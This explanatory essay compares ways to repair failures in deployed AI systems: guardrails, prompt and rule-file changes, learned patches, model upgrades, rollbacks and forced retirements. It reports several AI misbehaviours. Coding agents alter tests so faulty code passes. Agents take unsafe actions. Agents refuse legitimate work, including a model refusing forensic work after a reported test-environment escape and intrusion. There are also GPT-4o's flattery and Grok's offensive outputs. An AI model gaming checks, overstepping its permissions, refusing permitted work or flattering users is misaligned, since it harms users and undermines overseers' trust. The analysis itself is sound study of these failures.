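A block leaves the user without an answer, so many systems discard the failed text and ask the model to try again. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested whether retries work better when they use the reason for the block. The study gave four models 1,200 questions from fields such as medicine, law and programming. An automated evaluator scored 4,276 answers from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, reliability and transparency. An overall score below 7 counted as a failure, which left 426 answers to fix.

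With block-and-retry, the same model got up to three new attempts without feedback on what was wrong, and 49.1% of the answers reached a passing score. When the original model received the evaluator's feedback, 60.3% passed. When a separate model used the feedback to rewrite the answers, 96.9% passed.

Much of the gap between 49.1% and 96.9% comes from what the evaluator counted. More than 80% of all answers failed on each of transparency, accountability and inclusivity, partly because models seldom cite sources unless asked. With those three qualities excluded, block-and-retry succeeded in 79.8% of cases and feedback to the original model in 86.6%. The separate rewriting model still reached 96.9%, but usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. The original model's repairs showed no such loss.

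Language models judged both quality and usefulness, and the researchers, who make the tool, recommend checking those judgments against human experts in future. The rewriting model was also told to satisfy the same eight qualities that the evaluator scored, so part of its success may come from writing to suit the evaluator. Of the 169 answers that the original model failed to raise to a passing score, 21 got worse after the attempted repair.

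Feedback helps only if the evaluator has the right information. If the shop's evaluator relied on last year's page, it would have no basis for flagging "60 days". If it flagged only the tone, the customer would get a more polite reply with the same mistake.

### Checking an agent's actions

Verma and colleagues also placed their evaluator between agents and their tools. They wrote 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and system administration, and three people agreed on which actions were safe. They ran the four models through every scenario under four conditions, for a total of 6,400 runs.

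| Check | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6% |
| On the agent's text only | 8.1% |
| On the proposed action | 7.7% |
| On the proposed action, with a chance to revise the plan | 7.1% |

The paper's headline 33% reduction compares the first row with the last, so about two thirds of the unsafe actions still took place. This check was in the same position as a permission check, but it relied on a model's estimate of each action's risk, so it could only lower the rate of unsafe actions. The difference between checking the text and checking the action could also easily be due to chance.

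These averages combine models with very different results. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text check cut unsafe runs from 8.0% to 2.4%, while the action check cut them only to 6.8%. With GPT-5.3, unsafe runs started at 16.8% and no condition brought them below 13.2%. An operator who changes models should therefore test the guardrail again. In system administration, where commands vary and a fixed list of permitted actions is hard to write, 16.5% of runs were unsafe even with the fullest check, compared with 21.5% with no check.

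The check wrongly blocked about 2% of actions and had no measurable effect on how many tasks the agents completed. The completion rate is about 70% in the paper's text but 34–38% in a chart, which makes the finding harder to interpret, although neither set of figures shows a decline.

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) started with 642 documented cases in which coding agents had done something wrong, such as changing a test so that faulty code would pass it. They used 461 of these cases, from 282 tasks, to write 15 rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and a safe alternative. For the altered test, the agent must repair the code and rerun the test, unless the user asked for the test to be corrected.

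The researchers then tested the rules on 100 tasks they had kept separate. Each task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, among otherwise legitimate steps. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without.

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
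| Runs that handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Runs that refused or dropped legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful runs | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules lengthened the average run by only 3.9%. Abnormal behaviour disappeared in 41 of the 100 tasks, persisted in 33 and appeared for the first time in 3. The test tasks were new, so the rules can't have been written for those exact cases. But the tasks came from the same collection, and every run used the same software project, so the results may not carry over to other projects or to failures without a deliberate trap. The three reviewers agreed closely, but they could see which runs had used the rules, so they may have shared a bias.

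Dai and Wang call their rules guardrails, but the rules are only text added to the model's instructions. Nothing intercepts the agent's actions or changes its permissions, so it can still break any of the rules.

### What guardrails cost and where they stop

Every check on an answer takes time. Many chatbots display text while the model is still writing, so an output filter must either delay the display or withdraw text the customer has already started to read. Repair takes longer because the model has to rewrite the answer. In the RAIL Guard experiment, the typical failed answer needed two or three rounds. Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the server still has the conversation in memory, but it can't begin until the reply is finished.

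When a guardrail blocks legitimate work, the harm can go beyond delay. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused the forensic work. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open model without that restriction, delayed the investigators' response. Text about an attack looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender sends it, so a filter can't easily tell the two apart from the text alone.

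Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, the research group of a company that sells security products. He doesn't say how long the delay was, and one incident can't establish how often this happens. Still, security teams can easily follow his advice to record how often their model refuses legitimate requests and to have a fallback ready before an emergency. The shop could similarly send blocked questions about returns to an employee.

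The same incident occurred in a test for which OpenAI had deliberately removed the model's guardrails, according to Bianco. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, and offers Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, only to vetted users. The safeguards limit what most people can get from the model but do not change its abilities. At the shop, a filter on the website's chat window would not affect an email assistant that searches the same documents. Customers using the email assistant would still read "60 days" until the shop added a filter there too or removed the old page.

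## What can a change to the prompt guarantee?

Instead of adding a filter, the shop could add a line to its system prompt: "Returns close after 30 days." This takes minutes and needs no access to the model's weights. But the model could still give the wrong answer, because the line is only more text in its input.

### How an instruction acts on a model

An instruction in the prompt changes the probabilities from which the model picks each piece of text. Suppose that after the words "You can return the shoes within", the model gives the wrong number, "60", a probability of 2%, and a new instruction lowers it to 0.2%. In 10,000 such answers, the expected number of errors falls from 200 to 20. Nothing checks the finished answers against the instruction, so those 20 still reach customers.

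The shop couldn't close this gap by having the model always pick the most likely continuation. If the search returns last year's page and the customer has mentioned 60 days three times, "60" may be the most likely continuation despite the instruction.

Instructions can still have a large effect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, used a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of sentences. A model's answers met 22.2% of the requirements without the instructions and 85.6% with them, leaving about one in seven unmet.

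A prompt change therefore never gives the shop an enforced invariant. The shop can test the new prompt to put a statistical bound on how often the failure recurs, but it can explain what caused the failure only if it finds that an existing line in the prompt produced it.

### Where prompt changes work well and where they fail

Prompt changes are easy to undo, since the shop can restore the old text. They are also easy to test, because the shop can replay the same conversations with both prompts.

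A new line in the chatbot's prompt won't affect an email assistant that has its own prompt, and neither will a filter on the chat window.

Instructions can also interact. Suppose the shop's prompt still has an instruction to take the customer's side when documents conflict. The new line gives 30 days and the old page gives 60, so the model may follow that instruction and answer 60. The shop has to test the whole prompt, because the new line can look correct by itself.

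Evidence is mixed on whether long prompts make models follow instructions less well. Chakrabarti cites research in which compliance fell as the number of instructions grew. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with coding agents in which the length and structure of the instruction file made almost no difference to compliance. Compliance in that experiment fell as the agent wrote more code in one session.

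### Written rules compared with enforced checks

Much of the evidence on standing instructions comes from coding agents. Developers write rules for these agents in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the harness adds the rules to the model's input. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tests the effect of turning such rules into programs that check the agent's work.

One rule from Microsoft's VS Code project, for example, forbids the command "npm run compile". When an agent tries to run that command, a small program installed by ContextCov intercepts it, blocks it and displays the rule. Other checks search the agent's code for forbidden patterns or for files in the wrong place. A language model writes the checks in advance, and most of them run as ordinary code.

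Sharma tested an agent running GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 software projects. The agent had the written rules in every condition, and in two it also received up to five rounds of feedback, either from a second language model that reviewed its changes or from the executable checks.

| Condition | Final changes with no rule violations | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
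| Written rules and a reviewing model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Written rules and executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The checks eliminated violations of rules about commands and project structure. All the remaining violations were in the code itself. The average task took 422 seconds with the checks and 328 without them.

The 88.3% figure partly reflects how Sharma measured compliance, because the checks that counted violations at the end had also given the agent feedback as it worked. When people reviewed a sample of 384 of the checks' alerts about existing code, they judged only 82.8% correct. A language model had also written the rule files from the projects' documentation, and files that developers write themselves may be vaguer and harder to turn into code.

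Still, feedback alone doesn't explain the improvement, because compliance fell when the reviewing model gave feedback. A specific, repeatable error message seems to help more than a general critique. But strict checks can apply a rule too broadly. ContextCov turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on three competing tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder.

Cai and colleagues followed 160 rule changes in real projects and checked how well the code and other files complied with the new rules over the five updates before and after each change. Average compliance rose from 49.1% to 72.1%. This doesn't show that the AI tools obeyed the rules, because compliance had already reached 76.0% in the update that changed the rule. The developers may have corrected the code themselves in that update, or written down a practice they had just adopted.

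### Why rule files keep growing

Many developers respond to an AI error by writing another rule. In a survey of 99 developers by Cai and colleagues, 77.8% said they changed rules to correct AI errors, and 48.5% said they built up their rule files by adding a rule whenever the AI made a mistake.

In project histories, by contrast, Cai and colleagues classified the reasons for 504 rule changes and found only 32 corrections (6.3%). The difference may be because developers remember corrections better than routine additions, or because they seldom record the error that led to a rule. In 22 of the 32 corrections, developers added a new rule instead of editing or deleting an old one. Cai and colleagues say the new rules are typically prohibitions.

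Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions in the rule files of 1,867 software projects. The average file grew 226% in length over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39 instructions. Developers made 67.2% of all removals in wholesale rewrites that deleted at least three quarters of a file. The 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through their first rewrite grew faster afterward, by 4.8% per update compared with 2.8% before.

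Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added an instruction. Anyone can add a line after a failure, but deleting it safely requires knowing what it prevents. As with the two outdated pages, testing one line at a time can mislead when two lines do the same job. To rule this out, a developer would have to test every combination of lines, and 39 instructions have about 550 billion combinations (2^39). The deletion records fit Chakrabarti's explanation, since an instruction becomes less likely to be deleted as it gets older. If developers mainly deleted instructions because they were out of date, older instructions should be more likely to be deleted.

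In an experiment, Chakrabarti had language models maintain prompts over 51 rounds of feedback. Some could attach comments explaining why they had added each instruction. Later maintainers saw the comments, but the model that carried out the task did not. Without comments, the final prompts had 211.3% more instructions than the benchmark's original set. With comments, they had only 1.4% more. But the comments did not make the prompts more effective. Both groups met 44.0% of the requirements, compared with 85.6% for the original instructions.

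The shop could write a comment like this beside its new line: "Added because the search returned last year's policy. Test without this line once the old page is gone." Only 0.9% of the instructions in Chakrabarti's collection had a recorded reason.

### Testing whether old fixes are still needed

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, October 2026) examines what happens to such fixes after people add them. It covers six weeks in one person's private collection of documents and scripts for job applications, language learning and administrative deadlines. Three AI agent tools edited the collection every day under a shared set of rules.

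Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures. In 39 cases, the same kind of failure happened again after the fix. In 8 cases, it did not happen again for at least seven days. The outcome of the remaining 71 is unknown, because 53 of the fixes were less than a week old when the study ended and the records on the other 18 gave no evidence either way.

We can't tell from these numbers how effective written rules are. Only 23 of the 118 failures led to a new or edited written rule, while 38 led to a change in code. In the remaining 57 cases, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi only corrected the affected document or record, which does nothing to prevent the next error.

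Outdated documentation was the largest group, with 48 failures, although audits on a single day found 35 of them. Each new automatic check stopped one form of the problem, but another appeared within nine days. Asking a model to look for outdated statements only partly solved the problem. The best of three models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found about half of 47 known outdated statements in a single audit, and all nine audits across the three models missed the same 12.

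The main rule file also grew, from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then limited its size, and rules moved into other files. The total peaked at 17,366 words, fell by 32% after a manual clean-up, and then grew by 27% before the study ended.

To test whether old fixes were still needed, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five past failures and made two copies of the collection for each, one from just before the fix and one identical except that it included the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy.

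| Past failure | Fix | Failed without the fix | Failed with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left old totals in the documentation after adding a file | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiped unsaved notes with a reset command | Program that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
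| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

The model completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the old failure did not occur even without the fix. But only the reversed-decision task tests whether a written rule has become unnecessary. In the cover-letter task, both copies included the written ban on dashes, and only the automatic check was missing. In the reset task, the model never tried the dangerous command, so the runs did not test what the blocking program would do in the rarer case where it did.

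In the fifth task, two instructions interacted. The rules also told agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The copies contained old deadlines, but the computer's clock showed the real date, so the deadlines looked urgent. The model followed that rule and declined the task all six times, which left the rule on time estimates untested.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated two of the tasks with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, overestimated the time in 2 of 3 runs without the written rule and in 2 of 3 with it. Claude Sonnet 5 used a forbidden dash once while the automatic check was active. The check rejected the letter, and the model removed the dash.

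With three runs per condition, these results are only suggestive. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few runs, but the full formula, (1 − p)^3 = 0.05, gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the failure rate when all three runs pass. Without the rule, the model could quote reversed decisions more than half the time and still plausibly pass three runs. Even the clearest contrast, 3 failures in 3 runs versus 0 in 2, is not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

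Hassanzadeh Aliabadi designed the system, wrote most of the fixes and chose which failures to replay, all in a single collection of files. The original failures mostly involved other models, and the reconstructed tasks may lack whatever triggered them. It is therefore unclear whether the newer model avoids these mistakes.

The method is more useful than these results. Together, the 30 runs took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55, so 300 runs without a given rule would cost about $35. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and repeating the test when the model changes.

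### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI blamed Grok's instructions for two incidents. The first was the "white genocide" episode of May 2025. According to the company's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

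Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process, and that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees from editing them without a review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These measures were meant to keep unreviewed text out of the prompt in future, not just to delete the offending text.

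In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, some of which praised Hitler, after unwanted instructions reached it another way. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code update on 7 July had added outdated instructions to Grok's input. The update was live for 16 hours.

xAI said it had used ablations to find the lines responsible. Its statement, which Willison quotes, blamed three instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

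If xAI's account is right, removing those lines fixed the cause of the failure. But Willison points out that the instruction about political correctness doesn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. So publishing prompts, one of the remedies from May, hadn't exposed the text that xAI blamed in July. Willison recommends publishing every new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the weekend of 4 July. PolitiFact reports that the new text told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Two sets of instructions had therefore changed within a few days, and either or both could have contributed. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, pointed to the model as well. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025),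 he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level."

These explanations are compatible. An instruction can make offensive text much more likely only if the model can produce such text, and training determines how strongly the model responds to the instruction.

A New York Times test supports the view that the prompt mattered. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters gave Grok system prompts that xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 political questions. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the 16 May prompt but took a position under the early July prompt, which called for politically incorrect answers.

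Related failures followed within days in the newly released Grok 4. In a statement that Willison quoted on 15 July, xAI said that when users asked the model for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about the earlier failure, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion on a subject, the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said about it. xAI responded to both problems by editing the prompts again.

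Deleting a line from the prompt couldn't have stopped Grok 4 from searching for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the system prompt did not tell the model to consider them. According to xAI, the model inferred from its maker's identity that it should look for the company's position. An added instruction can make such searches rarer, but it doesn't remove the tendency from the model.

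### Learned policy patches

Musk expected the next foundation model to do better. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested a quicker option that lies between a written instruction and retraining. Its "policy patch" is a block of trained numbers placed before the user's text instead of a written instruction. The patch is 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), but it doesn't have to correspond to any actual words. Training adjusts only these numbers and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

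The patch is meant to make the original model's probabilities resemble those of a safer model. In the first stage of training, the patch learns to make the original model reproduce the safer model's answers. In the second, it learns to make those answers more likely than the original model's unsafe ones. The vendor needs only the text of the safer model's answers, so the safer model can be one whose weights the vendor can't see.

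On the open model Llama-2-7B, a patch reduced toxic language by 69%. LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable components inside the model, reduced it by 73%. The patch added parameters equal to 0.003% of the model's size and slowed its answers by 2.5%, compared with 0.59% and 24% for LoRA. The plain instruction "Generate safe responses" made little difference in the toxicity tests, so most of the benefit came from training the patch.

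Patches interfered with each other when the researchers combined them. On 120 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, with 25 answers to each, a patch against toxicity reduced the toxic rate from 100% to 43%. Averaging it with a patch against gender bias raised the rate back to 100%. The best compromise was a single patch trained first on toxicity and then on bias, with some of the toxicity examples mixed in again, which gave a toxic rate of 58%.

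The gender-bias patch alone appeared to eliminate toxicity, but the quality of the text fell sharply, and Arif and colleagues warn against counting this as a success. An operator who measured only toxicity would have chosen this patch.

Like a written instruction, a patch only changes how likely the model is to behave a certain way, and the old behaviour returns if someone removes it. A deployer can install a patch itself if it runs an open model. If it rents a closed model, it usually has to wait for the developer to apply one, because the service accepts text but not the numbers that make up a patch.

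## What can a new model version or a rollback guarantee?

A deployer that rents a closed model usually can't install a patch, but it can often choose between several versions of the model. Upgrading or rolling back may only require changing the model's name in the code. A newer model might use the date on last year's policy page and answer "30 days", or it might follow the search results more closely and give "60 days" more often than before, so the shop has to test it to find out.

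### How a better average can hide new failures

Developers usually present a new version with its average scores on standard tests. Suppose a deployer has 10,000 cases with known answers. The old model gets 9,000 right and the new one 9,300, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. But the two models don't fail on the same cases.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,800 | 200 | 9,000 |
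| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

The upgrade repaired 500 cases and broke 200, which are called negative flips. The negative flip rate is 2.2%, or 200 of the 9,000 cases that used to work. The upgraded model makes 700 errors, and 200 of them (about 29%) are new.

The averages can't show how many cases the new model breaks. A net gain of 300 could come from 300 repairs and no breakages, or from 1,000 repairs and 700 breakages if all 700 of the new model's errors are on cases the old model got right. The negative flip rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 7.8%, and the deployer needs a paired replay to find it.

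Researchers define the rate in two ways. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old model got right, as above. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all cases, which would give 2.0% in the example. The two figures differ much more when the old model was often wrong.

### Why a retrained model makes different mistakes

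Yan and colleagues at Amazon compared two copies of an image-recognition network that were trained on the same images and differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both copies classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If each copy was right in half of those disagreements, replacing one with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the test images, even though the two are equally accurate.

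The reason is that training reduces the average error, and many different settings of the weights reach about the same average with mistakes on different inputs. Unless the developer takes steps to preserve the old model's correct answers, a new model has no particular tendency to keep them.

Yan and colleagues trained a new network with a penalty for moving away from the old network's outputs, and made the penalty heavier on images that the old network had classified correctly. When they trained the same network twice, the penalty reduced negative flips (images that the old network classified correctly and the new one did not) from 6.44% of all images to 2.35%. The error rate barely changed, at 30.29% without the penalty and 30.47% with it. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced negative flips further, to 1.70%, but needed about 16 times as many parameters.

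Researchers at Apple adapted the idea to language models in *MUSCLE* (2024). After the underlying model is updated, they train a small added component, called a compatibility adapter, to keep the new version's gains while staying close to the old version where the old version was right. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that the adapter reduced negative flips by up to 40%, so at least 60% remained. Both methods require control over training, which a deployer renting a closed model doesn't have.

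### How much breaks when a language model changes

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. Cacioli therefore put 2,000 exam questions to each model ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, two small open models. The newer model was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, so the upgrade could have made a physics tutoring service less accurate.

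Cacioli also checked the results of comparing only one answer per question from each model. This comparison missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested much larger commercial models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each, and changed only the model's name between runs. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

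| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
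| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made answers to some questions reliably better and answers to others reliably worse, whether the average rose or fell. When Xu and Wu randomly swapped the version labels 1,000 times, they almost never found a reliable change by the same criteria, so chance doesn't explain these results. But they deliberately chose tests on which the models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In a product that handles mostly easy questions, the shares of questions with reliable changes would probably be smaller.

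The drop in following instructions came almost entirely from formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under looser scoring that ignores surface formatting. A customer reading the shop's chat would hardly notice such a change, but a program that expects an order number in an exact format might stop working.

Sheng and Lu measured negative flip rates, the share of previously correct answers that become wrong, in five updates to small open models. The rates ranged from 2.6% to 23.6% on school-level mathematics and from 5.2% to 55.2% on harder mathematics. The highest rate came from an update to Mistral's 7B model that raised average accuracy by 1.8 points but lost 248 of 449 correct answers. Part of this loss may be due to chance, because Sheng and Lu used one answer per question and a weak model gets some hard questions right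 by luck.

A deployer could keep both versions and send only the riskiest requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with the 10% of requests on which the new model seemed most likely to have got worse. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in a third. The results were mixed because the old model failed on some requests that the new one would have answered correctly.

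The effect of an upgrade also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared models' grades with human judges' grades for how well passages answer search queries. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade 55.8% of the time on one dataset and 60.3% on another, while its successor, GPT-5 Mini, matched it only 35.6% and 38.7% of the time. The same upgrade improved agreement on both datasets when a second prompt had the model check each passage against a list of questions.

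Under the simple prompt, 28.0% of all grades went from right to wrong, so the upgrade lost nearly half of the grades that used to be right. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but that can't be right, because losing that share would lower agreement by only about 16 points, and it fell by more than 20. Smaller updates did much less damage. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the figure was 2.3%.

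### What upgrades repair without a diagnosis

An upgrade can also remove whole classes of failure that nobody has investigated. In Sheng and Lu's test, Google's small open model Gemma 2 scored 35.6 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on school-level mathematics, and it got only 32 of the 657 questions wrong that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly. A deployer whose product made arithmetic mistakes could have spent months writing prompts and filters and achieved less. It could have upgraded without knowing whether the old model's mistakes came from its size, its training data or something else.

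Biased reasoning also became rarer across successive versions of Anthropic's Claude, and some written rules that developers added for older models may no longer be necessary. Trying a newer model early makes sense, especially if a failure looks like a general lack of ability. But if the fault is in the deployer's own documents or tools, the new model will receive the same bad input.

A repair that comes with a new model version can disappear in the next one. In Xu and Wu's test on 100 olympiad problems, GPT-5.5 was reliably better than GPT-5.4 on 17 problems, but GPT-5.6 Sol was reliably better than GPT-5.4 on only 10. So for at least 7 of the 17 problems, the reliable improvement was gone one version later. Without a causal explanation, a deployer has little basis for predicting what the next version will do.

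### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

A rollback also causes negative flips. In the example of 10,000 cases, going back to the old model repairs the 200 cases that the upgrade broke but breaks the 500 that the upgrade had repaired. Yu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in practice, where moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 broke 6.7% of the grades and moving back would break 21.8%. A rollback is therefore most attractive when the new failure is serious and the lost improvements are modest.

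OpenAI faced that situation when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. It described the case in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. For these updates, it often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so training favoured the kinds of answers users had liked.

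Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI decided to launch the update despite a few testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

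The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it could do quickly and expected to reduce much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

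OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up data probably added to the problem, since users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that this was widespread.

The rollback restored a version with more balanced answers. It also provided some evidence about the cause, because it removed the whole update. If flattery falls when the old version returns, something in the update probably contributed to it. This inference is slightly uncertain because OpenAI had changed the system prompt the night before. The rollback also couldn't separate the effects of the new reward signal, the memory changes and the fresher data. To do that, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model that each left out one change, and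 neither post reports such an experiment.

The rollback also removed whatever the update had improved. The earlier version may have had the same problem, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The failure could have returned if the company had trained its next model with the same mix of reward signals.

OpenAI therefore announced changes to its training and release process. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on their feedback, and would adjust its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, and committed to blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even if user trial results look good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early testing phase and to give more weight to hands-on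 testing.

Much of this addresses why nobody stopped the failure before launch rather than why it happened. The posts describe intentions and give no measurements of whether the new checks work.

### Silent updates and pinned versions

OpenAI also admitted that it was a mistake not to announce the April update in advance. It had expected the update to be subtle. A deployer who isn't told about an update sees its product change without having changed anything itself, and may waste days looking for the cause in its own prompt and documents.

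*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared how often three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 met particular requirements, such as mentioning customer support. Most results stayed stable or improved, but 22.9% got worse. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers can skim.

Of the requirements that the prompt didn't state, 5.9% got worse by more than 20%, nearly twice the share among stated requirements. For example, an update could stop the shop's chatbot from offering the customer service number after a refused return, which it had always done without being told to. The shop might not notice, because it never wrote the requirement down or tested for it.

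Deployers can pin a version by requesting a dated model name, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. Pinning keeps the weights the same, so deployers can choose when to upgrade and test the new version first. It doesn't fix existing failures, and the provider can still change the serving software around the model.

### Forced retirement

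Pinning a rented model works only as long as the provider keeps the model running. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), OpenAI plans to shut down six models on 23 October 2026, including GPT-4 and o4-mini. After that, requests to those models will fail, whatever name the deployer uses. OpenAI gave about six months' notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its publicly released models, and some preview models from OpenAI and Google can disappear with two weeks' notice. A deployer that runs an open model on its own machines can keep it as long as it likes.

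Kim searched the public code site GitHub for changes that replaced retired models and estimated that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. Only 9% of these late changes came within a week of the shutdown. Reviewers classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live system and 45% as planned work with no mention of a failure, so not all the products had broken. Public projects also include abandoned experiments, so companies with paying customers may replace retired models sooner.

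Longer notice seems to help developers move on time. About 89% of the moves away from Anthropic's retired models came late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that closed after a year's notice. Leaving that service required developers to rewrite code instead of changing a name, which may have made them plan ahead.

Some products hid the failure. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time when its model was missing. Few of the developers who did switch models seem to have checked how the new one behaved. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, and about 93% of the moves from retired models just replaced one model name with another.

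*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that has to replace a retired model about once a year, in every product that uses it. The study points out that a prompt written for the old model can make a good replacement look bad. But if the company also rewrites the prompt, it changes two conditions at once. Running the replacement with the old prompt and then with the new one would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

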